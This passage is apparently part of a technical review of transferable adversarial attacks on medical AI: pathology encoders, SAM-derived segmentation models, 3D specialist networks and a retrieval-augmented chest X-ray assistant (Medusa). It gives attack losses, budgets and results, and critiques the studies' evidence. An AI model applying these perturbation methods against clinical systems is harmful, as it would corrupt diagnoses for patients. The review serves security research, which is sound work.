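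The budget of 20/255 is large compared with the 8/255 that Hu and colleagues used on photographs and the 12/255 that Huang and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues call their changes visually imperceptible, yet they also write that the pattern caused clear visual changes in tiles from another dataset. They support the claim of imperceptibility with example images, whereas Foote and colleagues had a trained pathologist judge the altered tiles. Damage to all seven encoders grew with the budget, so a fainter pattern would transfer less.

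On UNI2-h, Wang and colleagues then compared the universal pattern with more specialised ones, for which they used the correct labels and the trained head.

| Attack on UNI2-h | Accuracy on tiles used to compute it | Accuracy on new tiles |
|---|---|---|
| One pattern per tile | 0.00% | 95.00% |
| One pattern per tissue class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| One pattern for all tiles (UTAP) | 14.10% | 12.27% |

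A pattern made for one tile is very effective on that tile but has almost no effect on another. The class-specific pattern works on new tiles of its own class but has little effect on other classes. Both results measure transfer between images on the same encoder. Someone who wanted to alter one patient's diagnosis might already have the tile, and would need to know whether a pattern made for it also works on a different encoder. The FGSM results partly answer this question, but the table doesn't show whether the stronger tile-specific attack transfers between encoders.

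In a further experiment, the attack switched surrogates at random every eight steps, drawing from a fixed pool of encoders. With larger pools, the attack transferred more broadly and evenly to encoders outside the pool but did less damage to each encoder inside it. Encoders in the pool still lost markedly more accuracy than those outside. Huang and colleagues likewise found that using more surrogates improved transfer between CLIP encoders. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a hospital uses would therefore do better with a large pool, while one who does know would do better to attack that encoder directly.

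### Other tissue and other networks

Wang and colleagues revised their result on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples. In the preprint, they reported that adding the colorectal pattern to tiles from six tumour types reduced accuracy by about 20% across all the encoders. The journal version gives drops of 16.1% to 51.6%, so some encoders were far more vulnerable on unfamiliar tissue than the preprint suggested. The reason for the change is unclear, because both versions describe the same six tumour types and the same cropping.

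The journal version adds four more datasets. Accuracy fell to as low as about 22% on lung and colon tissue and about 14% on stomach cancer. Each dataset had its own head on the same frozen encoders, so these results also support claim (a), that one perturbation can harm many tasks. However, all the tasks are tile-level tissue classification, and Wang and colleagues leave segmentation and cell counting for later work.

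Every target in the preprint was a vision transformer. Wang and colleagues have since tested the pattern on two convolutional networks for pathology, KimiaNet and CSCO, which slide small filters across the image instead of dividing it into patches. The pattern lowered the accuracy of both, so its effect is not specific to transformers. On the lung and colon images, KimiaNet's accuracy fell from 92.75% to 46.89% and CSCO's from 83.14% to 20.01%. On TCGA, KimiaNet's fell from 87.21% to 57.51% and CSCO's from 51.03% to 11.59%.

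They also tested CONCH, an image-text encoder for pathology. With a linear head, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 78.9%, a much smaller drop than for Virchow2 or Prov-GigaPath. When CONCH instead chose the class whose text description was closest to the tile, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 69.8%.

Wang and colleagues attacked SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about whole slides. They computed a new pattern on CONCH, the encoder SlideChat uses to process tiles, so this attack did not test transfer between encoders. Accuracy on oestrogen-receptor status fell from 79.3% to 60.6%, but the average over all tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%. They conclude that the disruptions accumulate across the slide, but an average loss of about five points is weak support for this. Such a loss would also be expected if combining many tiles, or generating answers with the language model, reduced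 the attack's effect.

In all these tests, the researchers added the pattern to tiles that software had already cut out. They also describe how an attacker might alter a stored slide or embed a pattern in the glass, but they tested neither. If a hospital divided the slide into tiles at different positions or scanned it at another magnification, the pattern would no longer line up with the tiles as it did during the search.

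### Family resemblance or convergence?

Some of the seven encoders are related. Virchow and Virchow2 come from the company Paige, and H-optimus-0 and H-optimus-1 come from Bioptimus. H0-mini is distilled from H-optimus-0, meaning its developers trained a smaller network to reproduce that model's features. UNI2-h and Prov-GigaPath are not closely related to each other or to the other encoders.

Wang and colleagues made a pattern on each of the seven encoders and tested it on all seven, which gives 42 pairs of a surrogate and a different target. In eight of these pairs, both encoders are from the same family (two pairs for Virchow and six for H-optimus). They report a high degree of transfer across all pairs but do not compare families. The exact accuracies they quote are for patterns made on UNI2-h, which has no relative among the seven, so we can't tell from them whether transfer is stronger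 within a family than between families.

Attacks can transfer between unrelated encoders. Virchow and Virchow2 come from a different developer than UNI2-h and still lost most of their accuracy to its pattern. To measure what relatedness adds, researchers could attack H0-mini with patterns from H-optimus-0 and UNI2-h that are equally damaging to their own surrogates. H0-mini is an especially informative target because it was distilled from H-optimus-0, which carries over features while changing the network. If the H-optimus-0 pattern did much better, inherited features would be a likely reason. Relatedness also matters in the multi-surrogate experiment, because an encoder outside the surrogate pool is not an independent test if a related encoder is in the pool.

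In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer because the encoders, though trained independently on separate slides, all learned to represent tissue in a similar way. They based this on one method working on many encoders. But all seven encoders are also vision transformers, and UNI2-h and Virchow share the DINOv2 training recipe. A common architecture or recipe could produce shared weaknesses even if the encoders had learned rather different things about tissue.

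*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) reports the entropy of several pretraining datasets, which rises with the diversity of the data. It is 4.03 for the first UNI, 3.97 for Virchow2, 3.31 for Virchow and 2.21 for Prov-GigaPath. Prov-GigaPath, with the least varied data, was also the least affected by the UNI2-h pattern. But Virchow and Virchow2 were affected almost equally, though their data clearly differ in diversity, and the figure for UNI may not hold for UNI2-h. Three targets are too few to separate the effect of the data from those of model size and preprocessing. Model size varies a lot. Bioptimus reports 1.1 billion parameters for H-optimus-1, compared with 681 million for UNI2-h.

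The journal version replaces the sentence about convergence with a "dual vulnerability", consisting of the transformer's patch grid and a shared reliance on cell nuclei. The pattern has a visible grid, and at high contrast it shows dark spots that resemble scattered nuclei. Wang and colleagues argue that these false nuclei distract every pathology encoder, because nuclei are central to diagnosis.

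The convolutional networks have no such patches, which is evidence against the grid as a full explanation. The grid lines may also come partly from the method, because the edges of the random masks line up exactly with those of the patches. The nuclei explanation fits the convolutional results better, but it is based on how the pattern looks. A direct test would be to add dark spots of the same size and contrast at random positions, without optimisation. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the vulnerability would have little to do with the details of UNI2-h.

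CONCH's result suggests that the training method matters. CONCH comes from the same laboratory as UNI2-h but was trained on images paired with text. It lost 17 points, while Virchow2, from another developer, lost 72. Differences in size or preprocessing could also have contributed.

Every surrogate in the study is a pathology foundation model, so the results can't show that pathology pretraining makes a surrogate effective. Hu and colleagues addressed this problem for photographs by comparing CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same architecture. A similar test here would run the same search on a transformer trained on everyday photographs. If the resulting pattern also brought Virchow2 down to about 25%, a common representation of tissue would not be needed to explain the transfer. The study provides strong evidence that attacks transfer between separately developed pathology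 encoders at a large budget, but much weaker evidence about why they transfer.

### One altered tile in a whole slide

Diagnosis usually depends on the whole slide, which can contain thousands of tiles. In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) attacked three foundation models that process whole slides: CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN. Each has an extractor, which produces an embedding for every tile, and an aggregator, which combines these into one slide embedding. The attacker alters a few tiles to maximize the mean squared difference between the original and new slide embeddings, without using labels.

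In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues altered one randomly chosen tile per slide, about 0.1% of the total. If the aggregator averaged 1,000 tiles, even a large change to one embedding would move z by only a thousandth as much. But aggregators can give some tiles far more weight than others, so an attack may change both a tile's content and its influence on the result. They did not test how much of the weakness comes from the extractor and how much from the aggregator.

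They adapted four standard attacks and used 300 slides for each task. The table gives accuracy before and after the FGSM version.

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-receptor status, breast cancer | 87.6 → 87.5 | 83.3 → 57.1 | 85.6 → 80.2 |
| Kidney cancer subtype | 96.4 → 93.6 | 90.0 → 44.4 | 94.5 → 79.1 |
| Lung cancer subtype | 93.1 → 92.3 | 93.1 → 54.5 | 96.2 → 85.3 |
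| Tumour in lymph node | 84.3 → 51.3 | 95.3 → 45.4 | 98.3 → 41.8 |
| Brain tumour subtype, 12 classes | 90.6 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 28.3 | 95.9 → 66.6 |
| IDH gene mutation, brain tumour | 91.1 → 89.6 | 88.6 → 51.5 | 92.0 → 84.5 |

These losses are much larger than the worst case of 20% that Liu and colleagues give in their abstract. The budget they state for the main experiment, 4/255, is also in doubt. For one of the other attacks, which uses momentum, the main results on lymph nodes and kidney cancer match the 16/255 results in a separate table, down to the standard deviations. The 4/255 results in that table are different. On lymph nodes, for example, TITAN scored 42.3% in the main results and at 16/255, but 50.9% at 4/255. The damage is large at either budget, but the main figures may be for 16/255 rather than 4/255.

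On the lymph-node task, the attack seems to cause mostly false alarms. TITAN scored 41.8% under attack, close to the 40% it would score by calling every slide a tumour, since 160 of the 399 slides contain one. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on normal slides than on tumour slides. This difference is plausible because one suspicious tile can be enough to make a slide positive, whereas hiding a tumour may require changing many tiles. However, some attacks on tumour slides did produce a normal result, even when the altered tile contained no tumour.

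None of these results shows transfer between foundation models, because Liu and colleagues had the weights and gradients of both the extractor and the aggregator. Only the heads were unknown, so the results show transfer across tasks, which bears on claim (a). The losses varied greatly between heads. With brain-tumour slides from the same collection, TITAN lost 29 points on the 12-class task and 8 on the mutation task, although Liu and colleagues drew slides separately for each task and the tasks had different numbers of classes. A natural next step would be to take Wang and colleagues' UNI2-h pattern, which cut Virchow's accuracy to 24.5%, and apply it to slides for PRISM, which uses Virchow as its extractor. This would test whether an attack computed on one foundation model transfers to another at the level of the whole slide.

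The single-tile attack may not transfer as well as UTAP. When Liu and colleagues added uniform noise of at most 1/255 to all tiles of attacked slides, TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes recovered from 42.8% to 98.5%, and PRISM's from 58.6% to 95.6%. As with the retinal images of Shams and colleagues, this suggests, but does not prove, that the alteration depends on details of the attacked encoder that another encoder may not share.

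Altering more tiles did far more damage than altering one tile more strongly. Attacking eight tiles together cut TITAN's accuracy on kidney cancer to 26.8%, whereas raising the perturbation limit on a single tile from 4/255 to 64/255 lowered it only from 81.7% to 76.4%. Liu and colleagues also found that the smallest model, CHIEF, was the most resistant and the largest, PRISM, the least. They propose that larger models are more sensitive to small changes, but a comparison of three models that also differ in training method and architecture can't establish this.

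### Resistance to poor images

Pathology foundation models look more robust in tests of image quality. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve of them with two ResNets, a standard type of convolutional network. They trained linear heads on the frozen encoders for four tumour-detection tasks, then applied eleven kinds of change to the images that can occur in practice, such as blur, rotation, compression and differences in staining.

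They generated the changes with *REET* (2022), a toolbox that searches for the most harmful version of each change within a limit. If T(x; φ) is the tile after a change with settings φ, such as the radius of a blur, the search solves

maximise L(f(T(x; φ)), y), subject to d(φ, φ₀) ≤ ε

where φ₀ leaves the tile unaltered, d measures the distance between settings and f now includes the head. The search follows gradients where it can and tries random settings where it can't. Yajnik and colleagues averaged the resulting AUROC over a range of limits to get a single score for each model and type of change, with 1 as the best possible value.

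The foundation models consistently did better than the ResNets, but even they scored only about 0.4 to 0.6, roughly the level of guessing, for changes to pixels such as noise, brightness and compression. Scores were about 0.6 to 0.75 for differences in stain, and about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom.

REET uses gradients to find harmful pixel noise, which makes this part of the benchmark a white-box attack. This explains why its scores for pixel noise are low, even though random noise had almost no effect in Wang and colleagues' control. Together, the two studies suggest that these encoders tolerate random noise well but optimised noise badly. The benchmark contains no transfer results because REET runs a separate search for each model.

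Encoders' robustness to poor images in the benchmark poorly predicted their robustness to UTAP. Virchow2 ranked among the most robust models in the benchmark, while encoders with more than a billion parameters, including Prov-GigaPath, did no better than mid-sized ones and occasionally worse. But the UNI2-h pattern lowered Virchow2's score by 72 points and Prov-GigaPath's by 48. A hospital that chose an encoder for its tolerance of poor images might therefore not get one that resists transferred attacks. Developers would have to test for the two separately, and probably train for them separately too, for example by including attacked images in the training data.

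Some of the damage UTAP did to KimiaNet and CSCO might come from the size of the disturbance rather than from features these two convolutional networks share with UNI2-h. ResNets, which are also convolutional, did particularly badly under changes to pixels, and Wang and colleagues describe their random-noise control only for the foundation models.

Other tests of everyday variation are less favourable to foundation models. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 models and found that all had robustness deficits, with embeddings that reflected the laboratory or scanner that produced a slide as well as the tissue in it. According to BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute, the benchmark balances tissue classes across medical centres to separate biological information from technical traces. Yajnik and colleagues also tested their models on tiles chosen to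 be unlike the training tiles. Every model lost accuracy, though the ResNets and the smaller, earlier transformers generally lost more.

The advantage over ResNets does not settle claim (d), that systems built on a shared encoder are more exposed than separate specialist models. Yajnik and colleagues kept the ResNets frozen and trained only a linear head, whereas a specialist model would normally have all its weights trained for the task. They also attacked each model separately, so the benchmark can't show whether one altered tile would fool several systems at once.

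## Segmentation models and the public models they are built on

Claim (b) implies that a model's public weights help an attacker even against a privately fine-tuned version, and researchers have tested this on SAM, the model MedSAM is based on. Others have run nearly the opposite test, computing attacks on specialist networks and applying them to a large medical foundation model. The results appear to conflict, since a medical model based on SAM failed almost completely, whereas the foundation model was more robust than the specialist networks.

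### From the public SAM to a private descendant

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, gave the attacker only SAM's public weights and the image to alter. The attacker did not know the target model's task, training data or new weights, and sent it no queries. The targets were three kinds of model derived from SAM, which outline organs in CT scans, shadows in photographs and camouflaged objects in photographs.

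The medical target was SAMed, whose developers fine-tuned SAM with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer multiplies its input by W + BA. In *Robust SAM*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) count about 144,000 trainable weights for this form of LoRA, far fewer than MedSAM's 94 million. SAMed therefore probably differs less from SAM than MedSAM does, which would make it an easier target.

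SAMed's decoder is fully retrained, so the attacker aims at the part that SAMed inherits, the image encoder. If f is SAM's public encoder, the basic attack solves

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 10/255 for every pixel value i

in ten steps. It succeeds if the fine-tuned encoder's embedding moves far enough as well.

### Why fine-tuning changes the gradient

Xia and colleagues state a proposition about what the attacker loses by using the old weights. They treat the encoder as a chain of m modules. In SAM, module i computes yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), starting from the image y₀ = x. In the descendant, it computes yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁) + hᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), where hᵢ is whatever fine-tuning added. By the chain rule, the gradient for the image is the product of the modules' derivatives. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final embedding, then

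surrogate's gradient = g · ∇fₘ · … · ∇f₁
target's gradient = g · (∇fₘ + ∇hₘ) · … · (∇f₁ + ∇h₁)

The attacker follows the surrogate's gradient but would need the target's. The difference between the two products is the deviation in the proposition.

Suppose a public model has two modules. The first computes 2a + 0.5b from pixel values a and b, and the second multiplies the result by 3. The gradient is (6, 1.5), so the attacker raises both values. Fine-tuning then changes the first module to 2a − 0.5b and the second module's factor to 4, which makes the target's gradient (8, −2). Raising both values by one unit now increases the output by 6, whereas raising a and lowering b by one unit each would increase it by 10. The sign change in the first module causes this shortfall, since the larger factor in the second lengthens the gradient without changing its direction.

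The proposition gives the form of the deviation but not its size. Xia and colleagues conclude that the deviation is large, but the formula would also hold if fine-tuning had changed almost nothing. As printed, the formula also evaluates the surrogate's derivatives at the target's intermediate outputs, which the attacker can't compute. In a real attack, the later modules of the two encoders receive different inputs, which is another source of deviation.

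To compensate, Xia and colleagues let random noise stand in for the unknown fine-tuning. They replace each ∇hᵢ with εᵢ · ∇fᵢ, where εᵢ is Gaussian noise, multiply out the product and drop every term with more than one noise factor. Let Δᵢ be the difference between module i's outputs for the altered and the original image. The attacker then solves

maximise ‖ Δₘ + (1/(m−1)) · Σᵢ εᵢΔᵢ ‖, with the sum over all modules before the last

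The first term is the shift in the final embedding, as in the basic attack, and the others are randomly weighted shifts in earlier layers. This is meant to produce a perturbation that still works after small, unpredictable changes to the encoder. The attack takes slightly longer, at 0.36 seconds per image instead of 0.32 on a consumer graphics card.

The derivation is loose, because each noise term should contain the derivatives of all the later modules, and the published version omits them. The new loss also differs from the basic one by using every layer instead of only the last. Hu and colleagues did this for CLIP without any noise, and it made their attack stronger too. Xia and colleagues did not try fixed weights in place of the random ones, so the improvement may come from the extra layers and not from the noise.

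The attack also starts its search from a universal pattern instead of the clean image. This pattern was computed on the largest version of SAM with 20,000 photographs, with the aim that it would disturb most images and become more harmful within a few steps on a new image. The full method, with the pattern and the noise, is called UMI-GRAT.

### Results on CT and on photographs

The table gives SAMed's average Dice score, multiplied by 100, and its average Hausdorff distance. MI-FGSM, the basic attack, is similar to PGD but carries momentum from one step to the next. BSR, the strongest of the five older attacks in the comparison, also shuffles and rotates blocks of the image.

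| Attack computed on SAM | Dice | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 |
| BSR | 25.7 | 94.48 |
| MI-FGSM with the universal pattern only | 37.54 | 70.13 |
| MI-FGSM with the noise loss only | 6.34 | 100.52 |
| UMI-GRAT (both) | 5.22 | 111.87 |

The basic attack alone halves the score, and the noise loss accounts for nearly all of the further drop. Results varied little across five runs on a subset of the images, in which SAMed averaged 31.35 under MI-FGSM (standard deviation 1.11) and 2.01 under UMI-GRAT (standard deviation 0.28).

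On photographs of camouflaged objects, the new method, UMI-GRAT, was about as effective as older attacks. On COD10K, the largest of three datasets, a measure of structural similarity between the predicted and correct outlines fell from 0.883 to 0.372 under MI-FGSM and to 0.360 under UMI-GRAT. On the other two datasets, the older attack ILPD lowered this measure slightly more than UMI-GRAT did. Shadow detection was more like the medical case, with the error rate rising from 1.43 to 4.31 under MI-FGSM and to 12.46 under UMI-GRAT.

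This pattern fits the proposition. SAM learned to outline objects in photographs, so fine-tuning it for camouflaged objects may change little that affects the attack, and the public model's gradient remains useful. Fine-tuning for shadows or CT organs has to change more. Encoder size can't explain the difference between the shadow and camouflage results, because both target models used the largest SAM encoder and the same kind of added layers. But the two tasks are scored with different metrics, and one medical target isn't enough to show how medical fine-tuning behaves in general.

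Attacks can weaken when the surrogate and target differ in size. Xia and colleagues attacked the three public sizes of SAM on photographs and scored how well the predicted outlines overlapped the correct ones, from 0 to 100. When MI-FGSM was computed on the smallest model, that model scored 5.23, the middle one 24.12 and the largest 34.96. With UMI-GRAT, the scores were 2.21, 9.27 and 15.41. When the middle model was the surrogate, however, UMI-GRAT transferred slightly worse than MI-FGSM. For the CT test, Xia and colleagues describe the surrogate only as open-source SAM, so it may have been the same size as SAMed's encoder. An attacker who had to guess the size might do less damage.

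The results show that an attacker can make a fine-tuned medical model fail using only the public model it was built on. They don't fully establish claim (b), because Xia and colleagues did not test attacks on SAMed crafted with a model unrelated to SAM. They also report no noise control, though noise at a budget of 10/255 is unlikely to explain a fall from 82 to 5.

### Changing the prompt

MedSAM needs a box from the user, whereas SAMed outlines all its organs without one. The box could make MedSAM harder to attack, because it still marks the right place when the image embedding is useless. If an attacked model just filled the box, a circular organ would still score a Dice of 0.88, but an attack that makes the model return an empty outline brings the score to zero.

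Long and colleagues tested whether attacks on SAM carry over between prompts. They counted an attack as successful only if the new outline overlapped the original by less than half under both a point prompt and a box prompt. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, attacks computed with a point prompt succeeded on 11.4% of images, and attacks computed with a box prompt succeeded on 35.7%.

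The paper's own attack doesn't depend on either type of prompt. It sets each channel of the image embedding to zero in turn, finds the five channels that matter most for points and the five that matter most for boxes, and disrupts those on both lists. This raised the success rate to 60.2%, but only to 15.7% at 8/255 and 5.7% at 4/255. Success rates were lower on SAM 2, the successor that also handles video, reaching 32.8% at the largest budget. All these attacks were white-box, so the results show transfer only across prompts.

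SAM 2 is relevant to medicine because software can treat the slices of a scan as the frames of a video. The user places a prompt on one frame, and the model follows the object through the rest using a memory of earlier frames. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that DarkSAM, an attack designed for SAM, cut SAM's overlap score by 98.25% of its clean value but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. It is unclear whether they reused perturbations from SAM or ran the method again on SAM 2. They suggest that the stored prompt and the memory keep SAM 2 tracking the object when a frame is damaged.

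Zhou and colleagues then designed a universal pattern for SAM 2 that changes the direction of each frame's embedding and makes successive frames look unrelated. They divided each frame into 256 regions and placed a random prompt in each so that the pattern would not depend on one prompt. The average score on clean videos was above 76%. When the smallest model was tested with points, patterns computed with points lowered the score to 37.7%, and patterns computed with boxes lowered it to 47.8%. On the next larger model, patterns computed with boxes lowered the score more (to 33.7%, against 38.1% for points), so changing the type of prompt did not consistently weaken the attack.

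The pattern also worked on Sam2long, but this model changes how SAM 2 uses its memory without further training, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuned descendants. Neither Long and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues attacked a medical model, and Zhou and colleagues write that transfer from SAM 2 to other segmentation systems remains unclear. Their results give reasons to expect that MedSAM, SAM-Med2D and medical versions of SAM 2 would react differently from SAMed, but neither group measured how much.

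### Attacks between specialist networks

Malik and colleagues trained six specialist networks from scratch on each of four datasets, and each network processes a whole three-dimensional scan in overlapping blocks. UNet and SegResNet are convolutional, UNETR and SwinUNETR combine transformers with convolutions, and UMamba-B and UMamba-E combine convolutions with Mamba, a design that links distant parts of an image with less computation than attention. The datasets were BTCV (30 abdominal CT scans), AbdomenCT-1k (1,112 abdominal CT scans), Hecktor (524 combined CT and PET scans of head and neck tumours) and ACDC (150 MRI scans of the heart). Each network in turn served as the surrogate for the other five.

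BTCV comes from the same public challenge as the CT images on which Xia and colleagues tested SAMed, so the two studies can be roughly compared. (The 3,779 "scans" in the SAMed test are presumably slices, since each BTCV scan has 80 to 225 slices.) With a budget of 8/255, PGD attacks crafted on one specialist network lowered the Dice scores of the other networks by only 1.3 to 4.4 points on average. No pixel-based attack lowered any of their scores by more than 11.3 points. MI-FGSM attacks crafted on SAM, with a budget of 10/255, lowered SAMed's score by 41 points.

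The large gap, despite similar budgets and clean scores, suggests that a shared base model matters a great deal. However, the comparison is not controlled, because SAMed works on two-dimensional slices and the specialists on three-dimensional blocks, and the two attacks have different objectives.

Malik and colleagues also used VAFA, an attack that works on frequencies instead of individual pixels. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a block of the scan as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail. VAFA rounds the strengths of these waves, which discards some information, and uses the surrogate's gradients to choose how coarsely to round each one. A parameter, q_max, limits the coarseness.

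The table shows how many Dice points the other five networks lost on average when SwinUNETR was the surrogate. The PGD attacks took 20 steps. The noise figures are averages over all six networks.

| Dataset | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 0.7 | 5.40 | 3.47 | 47.73 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 1.3 | 8.73 | 5.55 | 50.18 |
| Hecktor | 2.2 | 16.11 | 15.94 | 9.25 |
| ACDC | 1.3 | 5.78 | 5.19 | 27.06 |

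SwinUNETR was the strongest surrogate on all three CT datasets, where its best attack caused average losses of 47.73, 50.18 and 16.11 points. On ACDC, SegResNet was slightly stronger, with an average loss of 27.81 points. Malik and colleagues attribute SwinUNETR's strength to its mix of transformer and convolutional parts. But they class UNETR as the same kind of hybrid, and VAFA attacks generated on UNETR transferred less well than those generated on the plain UNet on both abdominal datasets.

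On the abdominal and heart scans, VAFA did far more damage than any pixel-based attack, but this may not be transfer in the usual sense. On ACDC, UNet lost 35.7 points when VAFA used UNet's own gradients and between 30.5 and 34.1 when it used another network's. The surrogate made so little difference that VAFA's rounding may simply degrade the scan for UNet. The surrogate mattered more for SegResNet, which lost 35.2 points when VAFA used SegResNet's own gradients and only 14 to 19 when it used another network's.

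The study's Gaussian noise can't settle this because it changes each pixel independently, and VAFA does not. A suitable control would round the waves at random within the same limit, q_max. This limit has a large effect in some cases. When Malik and colleagues computed VAFA on UMamba-B for BTCV, UNet lost 2.4 points with q_max at 20 and 40.5 with q_max at 30. A q_max value also can't be converted into a pixel budget such as 8/255. VAFA's scans were generally closer to the originals than those from the pixel attacks on an automatic measure of visual similarity, except on ACDC.

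Malik and colleagues tested which frequencies in the perturbation cause the damage by filtering out all but a chosen range. The low frequencies did most of the harm. This could help explain why VAFA transfers, because low frequencies produce gradual changes in brightness across an organ, which would affect any network regardless of its architecture. However, the test was run on the surrogate models themselves, so it only shows which frequencies harm a network whose gradients the attacker has.

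### Did large-scale training protect SAM-Med3D?

Malik and colleagues then tested the altered scans on SAM-Med3D, a SAM-style 3D medical model trained on a large collection of segmentation datasets. They report that pixel-based attacks did not transfer to it and that VAFA generally harmed it less than the specialist models. They attribute this to large-scale training.

The failure of the pixel attacks is weak evidence for that view, because on most of the datasets they barely transferred between the specialists either. VAFA provides a more informative comparison. The detailed results for SAM-Med3D contain no clean scores, so the table uses the scores under PGD as the baseline. Both attacks were generated on SwinUNETR, and the specialist figures are averages of the other five networks' published scores.

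| Dataset | SAM-Med3D, PGD → VAFA | Specialists, PGD → VAFA |
|---|---|---|
| BTCV | 73.1 → 65.2 | 73.4 → 29.2 |
| AbdomenCT-1k | 76.7 → 68.0 | 72.1 → 27.5 |
| Hecktor | 36.4 → 38.6 | 57.4 → 64.1 |
| ACDC | 61.6 → 43.3 | 78.9 → 57.1 |

SAM-Med3D was clearly more resistant than the specialist models on abdominal CT, but not on heart MRI. There it lost 18 points, or 30% of its starting score, while the specialists lost 22 points, or 28% of theirs. SegResNet, which was trained only on ACDC, lost just 14 points. On Hecktor, SAM-Med3D scored between 35 and 40 under every attack, but without a clean score it is impossible to tell whether the attacks failed or the model was already poor at finding these tumours.

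Even on abdominal CT, large-scale training is only one possible explanation for SAM-Med3D's resistance to the attacks. The surrogate and the specialists were trained on the same dataset, whereas SAM-Med3D was trained on a much broader collection, and Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well when the models' training images differed. SAM-Med3D also has a different architecture and, like SAM, takes a prompt, which can indicate where an organ lies even when the scan is damaged. Malik and colleagues don't describe the prompts they used. SAM-Med3D may therefore have resisted the attacks because it was unlike the surrogate, and a small model that was equally unlike it might have done as well.

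Researchers could separate the two explanations by training three more models with SAM-Med3D's architecture. One would be trained on the full collection from a different random start, to pair with the original. The other two would form a second pair, trained on BTCV alone from different random starts. All four models would receive the same prompts.

| Surrogate | Target | If large-scale training protects | If being unlike the surrogate protects |
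|---|---|---|---|
| SwinUNETR trained on BTCV | SAM-Med3D | Small loss | Small loss |
| SwinUNETR trained on BTCV | Small-data version | Large loss | Small loss |
| Twin of SAM-Med3D | SAM-Med3D | Small loss | Large loss |
| Twin of the small-data version | Small-data version | Large loss | Large loss |

The existing results cover only the case in which both explanations predict a small loss. Attacks between the twins would be the most informative, because the surrogate would be equally close to the target in both directions and the main difference would be the amount of training data. An attack from SwinUNETR on the small-data version would be harder to interpret, because the two models might fail together simply from sharing training scans. The experiment would also need clean scores and the random-rounding control.

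The results for SAMed already count against the idea that training on a large image collection generally protects a model from transfer attacks. SAMed is built on SAM, which learned from a vast collection of images, yet its Dice score fell to 5 when the attacker used a closely related model as the surrogate. SAM's training images were photographs, however, so training on scans might still offer some protection. Fine-tuning SAM-Med3D on one hospital's scans and attacking the result from SAM-Med3D's public weights, as Xia and colleagues did with SAM, would test this with fewer resources than the full experiment.

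## Biomedical image-text encoders and retrieval systems

Some medical assistants use a scan to look up older reports, then use those reports to write an answer. The lookup relies on an image-text encoder such as BiomedCLIP. Several of these encoders are public, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on some of them and use it against a system built on another.

### From a shifted embedding to a wrong report

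Contrastive training gives a chest X-ray and a matching report embeddings that point in similar directions. A hospital can therefore store the embeddings of many reports and, for a new scan x, retrieve the k reports r with the highest

cos( f_image(x), f_text(r) )

where f_image and f_text are the two encoders. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then receives these reports along with the scan and the user's question.

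In *Medusa*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such a system with k = 5 and attacked it. One database held 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal reports, and another had the same split for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Retrieval made the answers moderately more accurate. When LLaVA-Med generated them, accuracy on pneumonia rose from 72.1% without retrieval to between 78.4% and 85.4% with it, depending on the encoder.

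Suppose the five reports nearest to a healthy X-ray are all normal, with similarities between 0.30 and 0.32, and many pneumonia reports have a similarity of 0.29. An adversarial perturbation that lowers the normal reports' similarities by 0.02 and raises the pneumonia reports' by 0.02 fills all five places with pneumonia reports. The language model receives the full text of these reports without the similarity scores that would show how small the margin was.

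In one published example, the system described a normal heart and clear lungs when given an unaltered X-ray. With an attack budget of 8/255 on the same X-ray, it reported a mildly enlarged heart and oedema. At 32/255, it also mentioned a pacemaker and an old fracture near the shoulder, which it described as similar to the previous image. The system had no previous image, so these details presumably came from other patients' reports. The text also ruled out fluid around the lungs but later described that fluid as decreasing, a contradiction a radiologist might notice.

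The perturbation may not act only through retrieval. Shang and colleagues write that the system combines the retrieved reports with the "original image", but if a user uploads an altered X-ray, the system has only the altered version. If the language model also received that version, the attack might have disturbed the model's own image encoder. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and one of the attacker's surrogates was a smaller CLIP model. Testing the clean image with the wrong reports, and the altered image with the right ones, would separate the two effects.

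### How Medusa computes the perturbation

The attacker starts with the X-ray's correct report and K reports of the disease they want the system to find. Let v be the embedding of the altered image on a surrogate, t the embedding of the correct report, and w₁ to w_K those of the false reports. The attacker minimises

loss = −log [ Σₖ exp(cos(v, wₖ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(cos(v, wₖ)/τ) + exp(cos(v, t)/τ) ) ]

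with τ = 0.07. This is almost the loss that trains an image-text encoder, except that the false reports take the place of the correct caption. If the image has a similarity of 0.30 to the correct report and 0.20 to each of two false ones, the fraction is 0.32 and the loss 1.13. Changing the similarities to 0.25 and 0.30 raises the fraction to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.22. Because the false reports enter as a sum, the image can lower the loss by moving close to any of them.

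The attacker does not know the target's encoder, so Medusa averages this loss over several surrogates. Some are medical models, and one is a general-purpose CLIP model, which Shang and colleagues added so that the perturbation would depend less on quirks of medical models.

An average can hide a surrogate on which the attack fails. Medusa therefore adds a penalty inspired by invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for patterns which hold in every environment. Here each surrogate counts as an environment. If gⱼ is the gradient of surrogate j's loss with respect to its own embedding, and ḡ is the average of these gradients, then

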